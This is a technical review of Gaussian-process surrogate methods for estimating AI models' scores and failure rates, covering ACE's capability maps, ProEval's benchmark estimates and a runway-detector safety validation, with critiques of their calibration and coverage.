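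For the mathematics experiment, the researchers used the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini on all 78 capabilities and split the capabilities equally into a training half and a test half. The GP could choose only from the training half. As it added scores, they tracked its root-mean-square error and average posterior standard deviation on the 39 test capabilities. Both rules reduced the error at a similar pace, but Cohn's rule reduced the standard deviation faster. They report similar results for other subject models.

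Cohn's rule nearly guarantees the faster fall, because it minimises average variance and a random split scatters the test capabilities among the training ones. The faster fall brought little or no gain in accuracy. If two surrogates have the same error but one has a smaller predicted standard deviation, at least one of them has the wrong error bars on average. Either the error bars were too wide with MacKay's rule or too narrow with Cohn's, and the published results don't show which.

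The drop in prediction error is better evidence that the map is useful, but the error would fall even if the map were meaningless, because a GP that starts from two scores has a poor estimate of the subject's average, which improves as more scores come in. Comparing the GP with a surrogate that always predicts the average of the scores so far would separate this effect from any contribution of the map. Afkanpour and colleagues don't describe such a comparison, or one with choosing capabilities at random.

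### No count of scores inside the intervals

The paper does not report coverage, the share of test scores that fell inside the GP's intervals, in either the main text or the appendices. The appendices list five models' scores on individual capabilities and show the error and standard-deviation curves for further subject models.

The falling standard deviation can't substitute for that count. Suppose someone shuffled o3-mini's scores among the 78 capabilities, so that neighbours on the map had unrelated scores. With the kernel and noise variance fixed, both rules would choose the same capabilities in the same order as before, and the standard deviation would fall along the same curve, even though the predictions would be worthless.

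Refitting the kernel after each run offers some protection, but not at the start, because two scores contain almost no information about the length-scale or the noise.

Comparing the error with the standard deviation is a useful first check. For a calibrated surrogate, the mean squared error on measured scores should be about the average posterior variance plus the noise variance. But the two can match perfectly even when coverage is poor. Suppose the surrogate's predictive standard deviation for measured scores is 10 points at all 39 test capabilities, and its errors are 4 points at 33 of them and 24 points at the other six. The root-mean-square error is 10.1 points, very close to the predicted 10, yet the 95% intervals contain only 33 of the 39 scores, or 85%.

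Counting would require no new model runs, because the researchers already had the test scores. A single test half of 39 capabilities would give only a rough estimate, but repeating the random split would use all 78. Even then, the result would apply only to new capabilities from the same areas. A random split has less than one chance in a thousand of putting all of a ten-capability area in the test half, so when the GP predicts a score in an area that large, it has nearly always trained on other scores from that area. Holding out one area at a time would test predictions for an unfamiliar kind of mathematics.

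### Similar topics with different scores

ACE treats the score as a smooth function of position on the map. Afkanpour and colleagues support this assumption by citing three earlier studies in which language models' scores on related capabilities were correlated. Their own scores for o3-mini give it less support. The table summarises these scores for three of the ten areas, with standard deviations in percentage points.

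| Area | Capabilities | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 10 | 76% | 19 | 50% and 97% |
| Calculus and real analysis | 11 | 70% | 14 | 46% and 88% |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 64% | 26 | 30% and 95% |

The area accounts for about 7% of the variance among these 27 scores. A random division into groups of the same sizes would account for 8% on average, so for these three areas, knowing the area doesn't help predict the score. Sampling noise of about 4 points is far too small to explain the spread within each area. The embedding could still help by capturing finer similarities within an area, and some areas stand out. In logic, o3-mini scored 100% on four capabilities, including proof by induction. The other four models listed did too, even Llama 3.1 70B, which scored only 20% on functional equations, so the tasks may have been very easy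 or the marking too lenient.

Closely related names don't guarantee similar scores either. o3-mini scored 58% on "epsilon delta limits" and 86% on "epsilon delta proofs", and 68% on "eigenvalues and eigenvectors" but 95% on "eigenvalue methods". For the first pair, if the prior mean is 75%, the signal standard deviation is 18 points and the map implies a correlation of 0.9, the GP predicts 61% for proofs after the run on limits, with a 95% interval from 43% to 78%. The measured 86% is well outside that interval. With a correlation of 0.5, the prediction would be 67% and the interval would run from 36% to 98%. These pairs were picked for their contrast, but they show how much the error bars depend on where the encoder and the map place two texts.

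Difficulty is one likely reason for such gaps. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes a method for rating the demands of tasks, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a harder one. A short topic description may contain little information about how hard the tasks are. ADeLe instead rates tasks on 18 dimensions, mostly cognitive skills (*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*). An evaluator could use these ratings as GP inputs, so that easy and hard tasks on the same topic would be at different points.

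The way a model formats its answers may also affect its scores. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 1% on symmetric polynomials and 9% on abstract algebra, where Llama scored 48% and 87%. Since o1-mini scored 68% on nested radicals, it could probably do the algebra. More likely, the scoring code failed to recognise its answers, which no embedding of the topic would predict.

### What the map preserves

To support their use of the embedding, Afkanpour and colleagues first computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20 capabilities from five areas. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Pairs from the same area were more similar than pairs from different areas. They then plotted all 78 capabilities in two dimensions and found that both PCA and t-SNE kept the coarse structure, though t-SNE produced more distinct clusters. They conclude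 that the map preserves semantic relationships well enough for a GP to learn from it.

The encoder probably captures the subject matter, but the test is biased in its favour because each text included the name of its area. Two capabilities from the same area therefore shared some words whatever their descriptions contained. Leaving out the area name would be a fairer test. More distinct clusters are also not necessarily better for a GP. If scores vary as much within areas as they do in the table, a map that packs each area tightly together will make the correlations in the GP stronger than those in the scores.

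Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 for drawing data. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), a republication of their article, describes it as a technique that gives each data point a location in a two- or three-dimensional map. The method converts the distances between embeddings into a probability p for each pair, which is high for close neighbours, and computes a similar probability q from the distances on the map. It then moves the points to minimise

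Σ p log(p/q)

The weight p is large for close neighbours, so separating them on the map adds a lot to the total. Pairs that are far apart have a p near zero, so their exact distance on the map has little effect. Two clusters can therefore end up close together or far apart whether or not they are similar, and a different random start can rearrange them. A GP with a long length-scale would still use those distances, so data from one cluster would influence predictions for another that happened to be placed nearby.

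Standard t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new text on an existing map. In the o3-mini experiment, all 78 capabilities, including the test half, were on the map from the start. An evaluator who later adds a 79th has to run t-SNE again, which can move every other point and so change the GP's predictions and error bars even without new scores.

openTSNE, a software library, can add points to an existing map and includes techniques for arranging clusters more faithfully. This solves the practical problem but leaves a serious one for uncertainty. t-SNE adjusts its scale separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A capability unlike anything tested so far still gets neighbours, and can land right beside them. The GP would then state a small standard deviation for exactly the kind of capability where it should be least certain.

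PCA handles new texts more simply. It finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most and records each text's position along the first two. Yap (2025) points out that distances in PCA space carry information, unlike those in t-SNE, and that new data can be projected onto the same directions. A fixed formula therefore gives a 79th capability its coordinates without moving the other 78.

PCA can still hide how unusual a text is, because it keeps only two directions and discards the other 510. Suppose a new capability differs from a tested one by 0.3 in the two directions kept and by 0.4 in the rest. The full distance is 0.5, but the GP uses only 0.3. With a squared exponential kernel and a length-scale of 0.3, this raises the correlation between the two capabilities from 0.25 to 0.61. After one noise-free run on the tested capability, the standard deviation for the new one is then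 80% of its prior value instead of 97%. Yap notes that directions with little variance may carry meaningful signal. The evaluator can at least measure the discarded distance for each new text, and distrust the GP's interval when that distance is much larger than for the capabilities already tested.

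## ProEval: predicting a new model's errors from other models' scores

ACE used the text of tests to estimate how similar they are. An evaluator who already has other models' results on the same questions can measure similarity directly by checking which questions the models tend to fail together. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a GP from such results and uses it to estimate a new model's failure rate on a benchmark after running only a few questions. Google DeepMind released the method in April 2026.

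In ProEval, each configuration is one model on one question. The past models have answered every question, and the new model has answered almost none. ProEval scores a failure as 1 and a correct answer as 0, so a model's average score over the benchmark is its failure rate.

### A prior from past scores

Suppose P past models have answered all M questions, and yᵢⱼ is model i's score on question j. ProEval takes the prior mean and the kernel from the ordinary sample mean and covariance:

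prior mean: m₀(j) = (1/P) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ

kernel: k(j, l) = (1/(P − 1)) Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − m₀(j))(yᵢₗ − m₀(l))

The prior mean for a question is the share of the P past models that failed it. To get what Huang and colleagues call the question's score features, they subtract this mean from each past model's score and divide by √(P − 1). The kernel is the dot product of two questions' features, so two questions have a positive covariance if the same models tend to fail both. This kernel has no length-scale to fit. After each run on the new model, the usual posterior formulas update the predictions for all M questions.

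The evaluator mostly wants the average score S over the benchmark. Bayesian quadrature gives a distribution for it. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, define the term as numerical integration with a GP: the analyst puts a GP prior on a function, conditions it on a few values, and derives the distribution of the function's integral. Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan popularised the idea in the late 1980s. For a finite benchmark the integral is an average, and with C for the posterior covariance,

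mean of S = (1/M) Σⱼ m(j)

variance of S = (1/M²) Σⱼ Σₗ C(j, l)

The double sum contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, so the covariances largely determine the error bar. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has a posterior standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of S is 0.0095, or about one percentage point, if the errors are independent, but 0.095 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. A small mistake in the correlations can therefore make the error bar wrong by a factor of ten.

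An evaluator who tests a random sample of questions also gets an error bar, but computes it from the spread of the observed scores, and the random choice of questions justifies it. Mahsereci and Karvonen stress that the uncertainty in Bayesian quadrature comes from the prior and is an entirely different kind of uncertainty. They also consider some mismatch between the prior and the real function inevitable outside toy examples.

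ProEval chooses the next question x to reduce the variance of S as much as possible. With noise variance τ², testing x reduces it by

[(1/M) Σⱼ C(j, x)]² / (v(x) + τ²)

This rule squares the average covariance, whereas Cohn's rule, which ACE used, averages the squared covariances. Suppose a question has positive covariances with half the benchmark and equally large negative ones with the other half. It is useful under Cohn's rule, but its score gives no information about S. As with ACE's rules, the evaluator can apply this one before seeing any of the new model's scores, so they can choose a whole batch of questions in advance.

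### Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash

Huang and colleagues collected the scores of 16 models on up to nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 questions each. They treated one model at a time as new and compared its estimated failure rate with its rate on the full dataset. The table gives the absolute errors for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash using 1% of the questions (7 to 20), where 0.01 is one percentage point. In the last column, the surrogate had no past results for the dataset or the model. It used only the text embeddings of the questions and started from a failure rate of 0.5.

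| Dataset | Content | Random sampling | Score features | Raw prompt features, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | safety of chatbot replies | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.260 |
| DIVE | safety of generated images | 0.108 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| GQA | questions about images | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Jigsaw | toxic comments | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
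| MMLU | professional law | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.053 |
| StrategyQA | yes-or-no reasoning | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.134 |
| SVAMP | school mathematics | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| ToxicChat | toxic conversations | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Score features had a lower error than random sampling on all nine datasets. On GSM8K, their error was 0.013, compared with 0.040 for random sampling. Several variants of ProEval that round each prediction to 0 or 1 had an error of exactly 0.042 there, which suggests that they predicted no failures and that the true failure rate is about 4.2%. At that rate, a random sample of 13 questions contains no failures 57% of the time. Random sampling was therefore hardly more accurate on GSM8K than assuming that the model never fails, but score features were a real improvement.

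ProEval chooses questions deterministically, so each of its errors comes from a single run, while the errors for random sampling are averages over five runs. When Huang and colleagues kept the score features but chose the questions at random, the average error on GSM8K was 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.016 between runs. A single result of 0.013 is less than one standard deviation below that average.

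On new benchmarks, raw prompt features beat random sampling on six of the nine datasets, but the error on DICES was 0.260. The six successes may be partly luck. When the same features were combined with a prior mean based on past models' results, which should have helped, they beat random sampling on only two datasets, GSM8K and Jigsaw.

Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate. With score features, one or two questions were often enough. But they found the stopping point by comparing the estimate with the full result, which an evaluator trying to save runs would not have. That evaluator would have to use the stated variance of S to decide when to stop.

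### Questions that every past model answered correctly

If every past model answered a question correctly, that question's deviations, prior mean, variance and covariance with every other question are all zero. The GP then predicts success with no uncertainty about the underlying score. In this invented example, five past models have answered four questions, the new model has just failed question 1, and the noise variance is 0.05.

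| Question | Past scores (1 = failure) | Prior mean | Prior SD | Prediction after the run | SD after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the models that failed question 1 also failed question 2, so the predicted failure rate for question 2 rises from 0.20 to 0.46. The only model that failed question 3 passed question 1, so the prediction for question 3 falls. Question 4 has no covariance with question 1, so its prediction stays at zero. Testing the new model on question 4 would not change that prediction either. The GP would give a failure zero weight and treat it entirely as noise, even though it would be 4.5 noise standard deviations from the prediction.

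Five correct answers are weak evidence for so much confidence. If each of five models has a 10% chance of failing a question, there is a 59% chance that all five answer it correctly. Five correct answers give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the failure probability. Questions that all five models answer correctly are also common on easy benchmarks. If the models each fail 5% of the questions independently, all five will pass 77% of them, and the share is higher if they tend to fail the same ones. Huang and colleagues removed the questions with zero variance before plotting the covariances between questions for five models.

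The effect on the average can be large. Suppose every past model answered the same 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the new model fails 5% of those 700. These 35 failures add 3.5 percentage points to the true failure rate but nothing to the estimate or its variance. The selection rule never chooses one of the 700 while any other question would reduce the variance, because testing one of them would not reduce it. Likewise, if every past model failed a question, the GP predicts with zero variance that the new model will fail it too, which is a problem when the new model is stronger than all the earlier ones.

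Prompt features remove the zero variance. ProEval's raw version uses a text embedding of each question, as ACE did for capabilities, and its tuned version passes the embedding through a small neural network trained on past models' scores. Both use a Matérn kernel, so every question starts with the same positive variance regardless of how past models scored on it. Suppose the example has a prior mean of 0.2, a signal standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5 between questions 1 and 4. After the failure on question 1, the GP predicts 0.50 for question 4, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A failure on question 4 would no longer be surprising, but the prediction's accuracy now depends on whether questions with similar wording are similarly hard.

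This difference also matters for finding failures, ProEval's second purpose. The search considers questions whose predicted failure score plus a multiple of its standard deviation exceeds a threshold, and picks the one with the largest variance. With raw prompt features, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the questions the search picked from StrategyQA, compared with 17% of randomly picked ones. On GSM8K the shares were 30% and 7%. With score features, the same rule would give a value of zero to every question that all earlier models had answered correctly, so it would miss the failures that no earlier model had shown.

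### Source models unlike the new one

ProEval assumes that the score functions of all models, old and new, are draws from the same GP. If some past models fail for different reasons than the new one, their results distort both the prior mean and the correlations. Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with two target models, building the prior from every possible pair of source models. A poor pair gave errors up to 100 times as large as a good pair did, and the best pair was different for each target.

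The score-feature kernel helps explain why pairs of source models are so fragile. The GP assigns zero variance to any question on which the two models agree. If each fails 5% of the questions, they disagree on at most 10%, so at least 90% of the benchmark starts with no uncertainty. A single noise-free run on a question where they disagree then reduces the standard deviation to zero everywhere, and the prediction becomes an exact copy of the scores of whichever source model gave the same result on that question. The GP cannot represent a new model that resembles neither source. With only one source model, the covariance formula divides by zero.

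To avoid bad sources, ProEval describes each model by its question-level scores on other benchmarks, compresses these scores with PCA, and clusters the models using a mixture of normal distributions. It builds the prior only from models in the new model's cluster, and abstains if that cluster contains fewer than three. In a test with 78 combinations of model and benchmark, the method abstained on 17, and the mean error fell from 0.039 over all 78 to 0.027 over the remaining 61. These averages imply a mean error of about 0.082 on the 17 it declined, so the rule did screen out cases with higher error on average.

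The rule is less impressive next to using all the other models as sources. That approach gave estimates for all 78 cases with a mean error of 0.028, although its median error was slightly higher, at 0.013 instead of 0.011. Clustering seems to make the typical estimate slightly better but the worst ones much worse, unless the evaluator also abstains. The rule also needs earlier scores from the new model. Without them, ProEval can't assign the model to a cluster and uses all the past models. The decision to abstain doesn't use the GP's stated variance in either case, though that variance would be the natural warning if it were reliable.

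On GSM8K, score features had a lower error than random sampling for ten of the 16 target models, but a single bad case raised their mean error to 0.048, about the same as the 0.047 for random sampling. That case was Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, for which score features gave an error of 0.298 and random sampling gave 0.063. The published errors are absolute, so they don't show whether the estimate was too high or too low. An evaluator could tolerate occasional errors of 30 points if the error bar were wide whenever they occurred.

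### The theorem and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased and give a bound on its error. The theorem compares two estimates from the same n runs. One uses the prior learned from past models, and the other uses the true mean and kernel of the GP that supposedly generated all the models. Averaged over random draws of the models, the two are equal. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, they differ by at most a√(κ + τ²), where κ is an upper limit on the prior variance of any question and

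a² = 4M(n + 1 + 2√(nL) + 2L − 2/P) / ((P − n − 2)δ), with L = log(4M/δ)

The theorem assumes that the models are draws from one GP, that all past models answered the same questions, and that P is much larger than n. It does not bound how far the estimate is from the new model's actual failure rate, because even the estimate from the true prior has some error.

The bound was not informative in ProEval's own experiments. They used 16 models in total, so P was at most 15. On GSM8K, n was 13, which makes P − n − 2 at most zero, so there is no bound. For 1,319 questions, 13 runs, δ = 0.05 and the largest possible variance of a pass-fail score, 0.25, the bound falls below 1 only with about 1.6 million past models. Even a bound of 1 would be uninformative, because two failure rates can't differ by more than 1.

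Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only if the number of past models grows faster than the number of questions. They expect developers to have more past models than questions, because training produces many checkpoints and variants. But having more models than questions is not nearly enough, as the GSM8K figures show. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other closely, so they are not independent draws.

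The proof relies on a theorem from *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which also covers the posterior variance. There the news is worse, because a variance computed from a learned prior is too small on average, and the shortfall grows with each run on the new function. ProEval's covariance divides by P − 1 where the earlier work divides by P. Adjusted for this, the theorem gives

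average stated variance = (P − 1 − n)/(P − 1) × variance under the true prior

With 15 past models, the stated variance is on average half of what it should be after 7 runs and one fourteenth after 13. If every variance were too small by these factors, 95% intervals would cover about 83% of scores after 7 runs and 40% after 13, even if the predictions were as accurate as those from the true prior. The theorem assumes at least as many past functions as inputs. ProEval's experiments have fewer, but the factor depends only on the number of past models and the number of runs. ProEval adds a separate noise variance to its formulas, which should keep the stated variance from falling as far.

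On every question, the 15 models' deviations from their mean score sum to zero, so the score features span at most 14 dimensions. Without noise, running the new model on 14 suitable questions would determine the predictions for the whole benchmark and reduce every variance to zero. A budget of 1% of the questions is enough for at least 14 questions on seven of the nine datasets.

*Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* proposes dividing the stated variance by the factor. This works on average for draws from a GP, but it leaves a variance of zero unchanged. The variance is zero when the other models all have the same score on a question, which happens often with pass-fail scores. The theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes a continuous distribution, from which several draws are never exactly equal.

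Using prompt features may avoid the limit. With a stationary kernel, one model's results in different parts of the input space act somewhat like results from several models, and in one demonstration a GP learned a useful prior from only three functions with 200 points each. But this requires the stationarity assumption to hold, so that a given similarity in wording implies the same correlation between results for arithmetic prompts as for legal ones.

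### Pass-fail data and the missing coverage check

ProEval uses a normal distribution even though the scores can only be 0 or 1, which Huang and colleagues call a deliberate trade-off. A model designed for binary data would have no exact formula for the distribution of S or for learning the prior, and the approximations needed could introduce errors. They tried a GP classifier, which predicts the probability of failure through a curve that stays between 0 and 1. At the 1% budget, its error was 0.165 on StrategyQA and 0.052 on SVAMP, much higher than with score features on both. They say firm conclusions about GP classifiers would need more work.

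The choice is easier to defend for the average than for single questions. In the five-model example, the 95% interval for question 2 runs from −0.27 to 1.18, which is useless because it includes both possible outcomes. An average over a thousand questions can be close to normal even though each score is binary, if the covariances between the questions are right. Coverage of S is therefore the fairest test of ProEval's uncertainty.

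Huang and colleagues do not report that coverage in the main text or the appendices. Their tables list absolute errors, and the shaded bands in their plots show variation between repeated runs, not the GP's posterior standard deviation. As with ACE, checking the coverage would need no new model calls, because the researchers already have the estimate and the true failure rate for 140 combinations of model and dataset. The measured coverage would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if the combinations were independent, and a somewhat larger one in practice because they share models and datasets.

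Another way to use past models' scores avoids relying on the prior for the error bar. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also learn from other models which questions are hard, but use this only to predict scores and to decide how likely each question is to be drawn. If the evaluator draws question j with probability q, the estimate from that round is

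average prediction + (observed score − predicted score) / (Mq)

The second term corrects the bias of the predictions on average, however bad they are. The interval is based on the randomness in drawing the questions. With enough draws, its coverage approaches the stated level without any assumption about how the models resemble each other. Wu and colleagues report that the method needs as few as a fifth of the questions to produce intervals as narrow as those from uniform sampling.

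This method can also detect failures on questions with a perfect record, because it leaves every question some chance of selection. By default, that chance is at least 0.05/M in each round. A failure on the question least likely to be selected therefore counts 20 times. Over 1,200 rounds, one such failure moves the estimate by 1.7 percentage points. Over the 13 rounds of ProEval's GSM8K budget, it would move the estimate by 154 points, so the guarantee is of little use to an evaluator who can ask only a handful of questions.

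## A runway detector: failure probability over two simulator settings

ProEval averages a model's failures over a benchmark, counting every question equally. A system in an aircraft encounters some conditions far more often than others, and its failures under common conditions may be so rare that a random sample contains almost none. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) used a GP to estimate the failure probability of such a system, in an early use of a surrogate to evaluate AI.

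The system was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. Moss and colleagues developed the test with Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft. They generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the glide slope (the angle of descent towards the runway) from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles (7.4 km). In each run, they showed the network one image and recorded whether it missed the runway. The same image always gives the same result, so the runs have no sampling noise.

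### A surrogate for passes and failures

Moss and colleagues fit the GP to logits, which they keep finite by replacing a failure (1) with 0.99999 and a success (0) with 0.00001. They then divide each logit by 0.1. A failure enters the GP as +115 and a success as −115. With m(x) for the posterior mean on this scale, the predicted failure probability is, apart from a tiny correction,

f̂(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 m(x)))

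The prior mean is zero, which corresponds to a failure probability of 50%. The kernel is the Matérn 1/2, a rougher relative of the Matérn kernels described earlier:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d/ℓ)

Functions drawn from this GP are continuous but so jagged that they have no slope anywhere, which suits a detector that may switch abruptly from success to failure. Moss and colleagues fixed both the signal standard deviation s and the length-scale ℓ at 0.905 instead of fitting them. If the inputs keep their original units, the correlation between two settings is 0.33 whether they differ by one degree or by one nautical mile.

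The fixed signal standard deviation, s = 0.905, is too small for the data. Every observation is 115 units from the prior mean, or 127 prior standard deviations. Maximum likelihood would have set s to 115 after a single run. The posterior mean is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on s when observations are exact. But the posterior standard deviation can never exceed s, while results differ by 230, so an interval computed from it would be far too narrow.

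### Choosing the next three runs

In each iteration, the algorithm chooses one run by each of three rules:

1. *Uncertainty exploration* is MacKay's rule again, and picks the point with the largest posterior standard deviation. Only the order of the standard deviations matters here, so the wrong signal variance does no harm.
2. *Boundary refinement* looks for points where success and failure are about equally likely. It maximises [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1√v(x)] × p(x)^(1/t), where p(x) is the likelihood of the conditions in operation and t is the number of the iteration. The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest at f̂ = 0.5.
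3. *Failure region sampling* draws a point at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x). The region includes every point where f̂(x) + 0.1√v(x) is at least 0.5.

For the runway detector, p(x) is the product of two distributions, one for glide slope and one for distance. The glide slope distribution is normal, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, cut off at 4. A descent at 5 degrees is about 3,000 times less likely than one at 3 degrees. Boundary refinement gives it 3,000 times less weight in the first iteration, but the exponent 1/t reduces this factor to 2.2 by the tenth. The search therefore starts with the boundary near normal approaches and refines the rest later.

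After the last iteration, the algorithm evaluates the surrogate on a 500 × 500 grid of glide slopes and distances, and computes

estimated failure probability = Σ p(x) 1{f̂(x) ≥ 0.5} / Σ p(x)

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Moss and colleagues describe this weighting as a form of importance sampling, which can give unbiased estimates. Here, however, the weights apply to the surrogate's predictions and not to runs of the detector, so they can't correct a surrogate that is wrong.

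### Test problems with known failure probabilities

Moss and colleagues first tried the algorithm on three two-input formulas with known failure regions. *Representative* has a region shaped like the runway detector's, *Squares* has two separate square regions, and *Mixture* has three smooth ones. They compared the three rules with four methods that choose runs without using earlier results, including Latin hypercube and Sobol designs, which spread points evenly. Every method had 999 runs and used the same GP. The table gives the error as a share of the true failure probability.

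| Choice of runs | Representative | Squares | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Three rules together | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The rules helped greatly on two problems and only slightly on the third, where a regular grid was already accurate. On Representative, the surrogate fitted to the regular grid classified 99.3% of the input space correctly, the best of the four simpler designs, but its failure probability had the largest error. Most of the input space rarely occurs in operation, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy in the few places that determine the estimate. Drawing runs directly from the operating distribution gave no estimate on Representative with a budget of 252,500 runs.

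A further experiment on Squares tested the rules separately with only 90 runs. Boundary refinement alone had an error of 94%, probably because it kept refining one square and missed the other. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, nearly as good as the 3.6% for all three rules. Exploration's result may be partly luck, since evenly spread designs with eleven times as many runs did much worse on the same problem.

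These tests did not measure the coverage of an interval for the failure probability, even though the true answers were known, because the algorithm returns only a single number.

### 571 failures in 999 runs

On the runway detector, the algorithm found 571 failures in 999 runs, across several separate regions. It estimated a failure probability of 0.58% in operation, and the estimate stabilized after just over 400 runs. Random sampling from the operating distribution would have found about six failures in 999 runs, so the algorithm gives developers far more examples to fix.

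The evidence for the 0.58% estimate is weaker. Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so Moss and colleagues could not report an error. An estimate can stop changing even if the search has missed a region. Another 999 runs drawn at random from the operating distribution would have given an independent check that required no assumption about the kernel. If six had failed, the 95% confidence interval would have been 0.2% to 1.3%.

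### A misplaced boundary and the threshold at 0.5

The estimated failure rate depends on where the surrogate places the boundary between success and failure. In a hypothetical case with the glide slope fixed, the detector succeeds at 1.5 nautical miles and fails at 2.5. The two results are equally far from the prior mean, so the surrogate places the boundary halfway, at 2.0, and estimates that 4.5% of images fail. If the detector switches from success to failure only once, the true boundary could be anywhere between the two runs, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 13.4%.

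Thresholding turns f̂ into a definite success or failure, so the final estimate doesn't reflect the surrogate's uncertainty. In a region three length-scales beyond a single successful run, f̂ is 36%, but the region adds zero to the sum.

With the fixed signal standard deviation, the GP's own uncertainty would not have helped much. In the two-run case, the GP gives a failure probability between 2.5% and 97.5% only within 11 metres of the halfway point. With s = 115, the uncertain range between the runs would extend from about 1.6 to 2.4 nautical miles, which much better reflects what we can learn from two runs.

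Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, warn that estimates computed from the surrogate's mean pass its classification errors straight into the failure probability. In one of their examples, a GP fitted to 100 points followed the true function fairly well, but it still classified some failures as passes, so the estimate would have been too low. Their remedy begins by refining the boundary until further runs stop changing the estimate. It then draws a large sample of operating conditions and spends the remaining budget on those with the highest classification entropy:

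H(x) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), with q = Φ(m(x)/√v(x))

Here q is the GP's probability of failure at x, where failure means a value above zero. The final estimate uses actual results for the tested conditions and the surrogate's predictions for the rest. Making every standard deviation too small by the same factor doesn't change the order of the entropies, so this remedy would work even with the runway kernel. In the two-run case, it would test near 2.0 nautical miles and then keep halving the gap, so five runs would locate the boundary to within 0.03 nautical miles.

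An evaluator who needs an interval can use a result of Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*. At each x, the likelier outcome is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q). Let e be the average of this probability over operating conditions. The expected error of the thresholded estimate is then at most e, and Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives

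estimate ± e/0.05

as an interval with at least 95% probability under the GP. Sorokin and Rao know of no earlier method that turned the GP's uncertainty into such an interval. In their experiments, the intervals contained the true failure probability, and the actual error was usually at least ten times smaller than the stated one. They caution that the results depend heavily on the kernel and the prior mean.

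That caution applies to the runway kernel. In the two-run case, with the fixed signal standard deviation, the formula gives a failure probability of 4.0% to 5.0%, although the two runs are consistent with anything from 1.2% to 13.4%. With s = 115, it gives 0% to 100%. It is also hard to show with this formula that failures are rare. Even with an estimate of zero, the average chance of misclassification must be at most 5 in a million to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

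Importance sampling on the real system avoids this dependence. The evaluator runs the system more often where the surrogate predicts failures and weights the results to compensate. As in the method of Wu and colleagues, a poor surrogate then makes the estimate noisier but not biased, provided the sampling can reach every failure region. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) continues this line of research with a GP surrogate that it refines run by run.

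Most AI evaluations also have random results, which makes a threshold at 0.5 unsuitable. If a language model fails 5% of the time at every configuration, f̂ should be near 5% everywhere, so the thresholded estimate would be zero. Moss and colleagues apply the threshold only to deterministic systems. On a simulated decision problem with random outcomes and a failure probability of about 0.04%, roughly 9% of their runs found a failure.

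### The assumed operating conditions

Even a perfect boundary gives a wrong failure probability if p(x) is wrong. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on the choice of p(x) and suggest learning it from flight data.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, applied the method to a runway detector as part of an argument for certification. They assumed standard deviations of 0.3 degrees for glide slope and 1.5 nautical miles for distance, instead of the 0.5 and 1 used by Moss and colleagues. If a detector failed only beyond 2.76 nautical miles, this change would raise the failure probability from 0.58% to 5.9%. If it failed only when the glide slope was more than 1.38 degrees from normal, the change would lower the probability from 0.58% to about 0.0004%.

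Both papers report an estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, one after 333 iterations and the other after 33, even though they use different operating models. The agreement could be a coincidence, and it is hard to treat it as confirmation.

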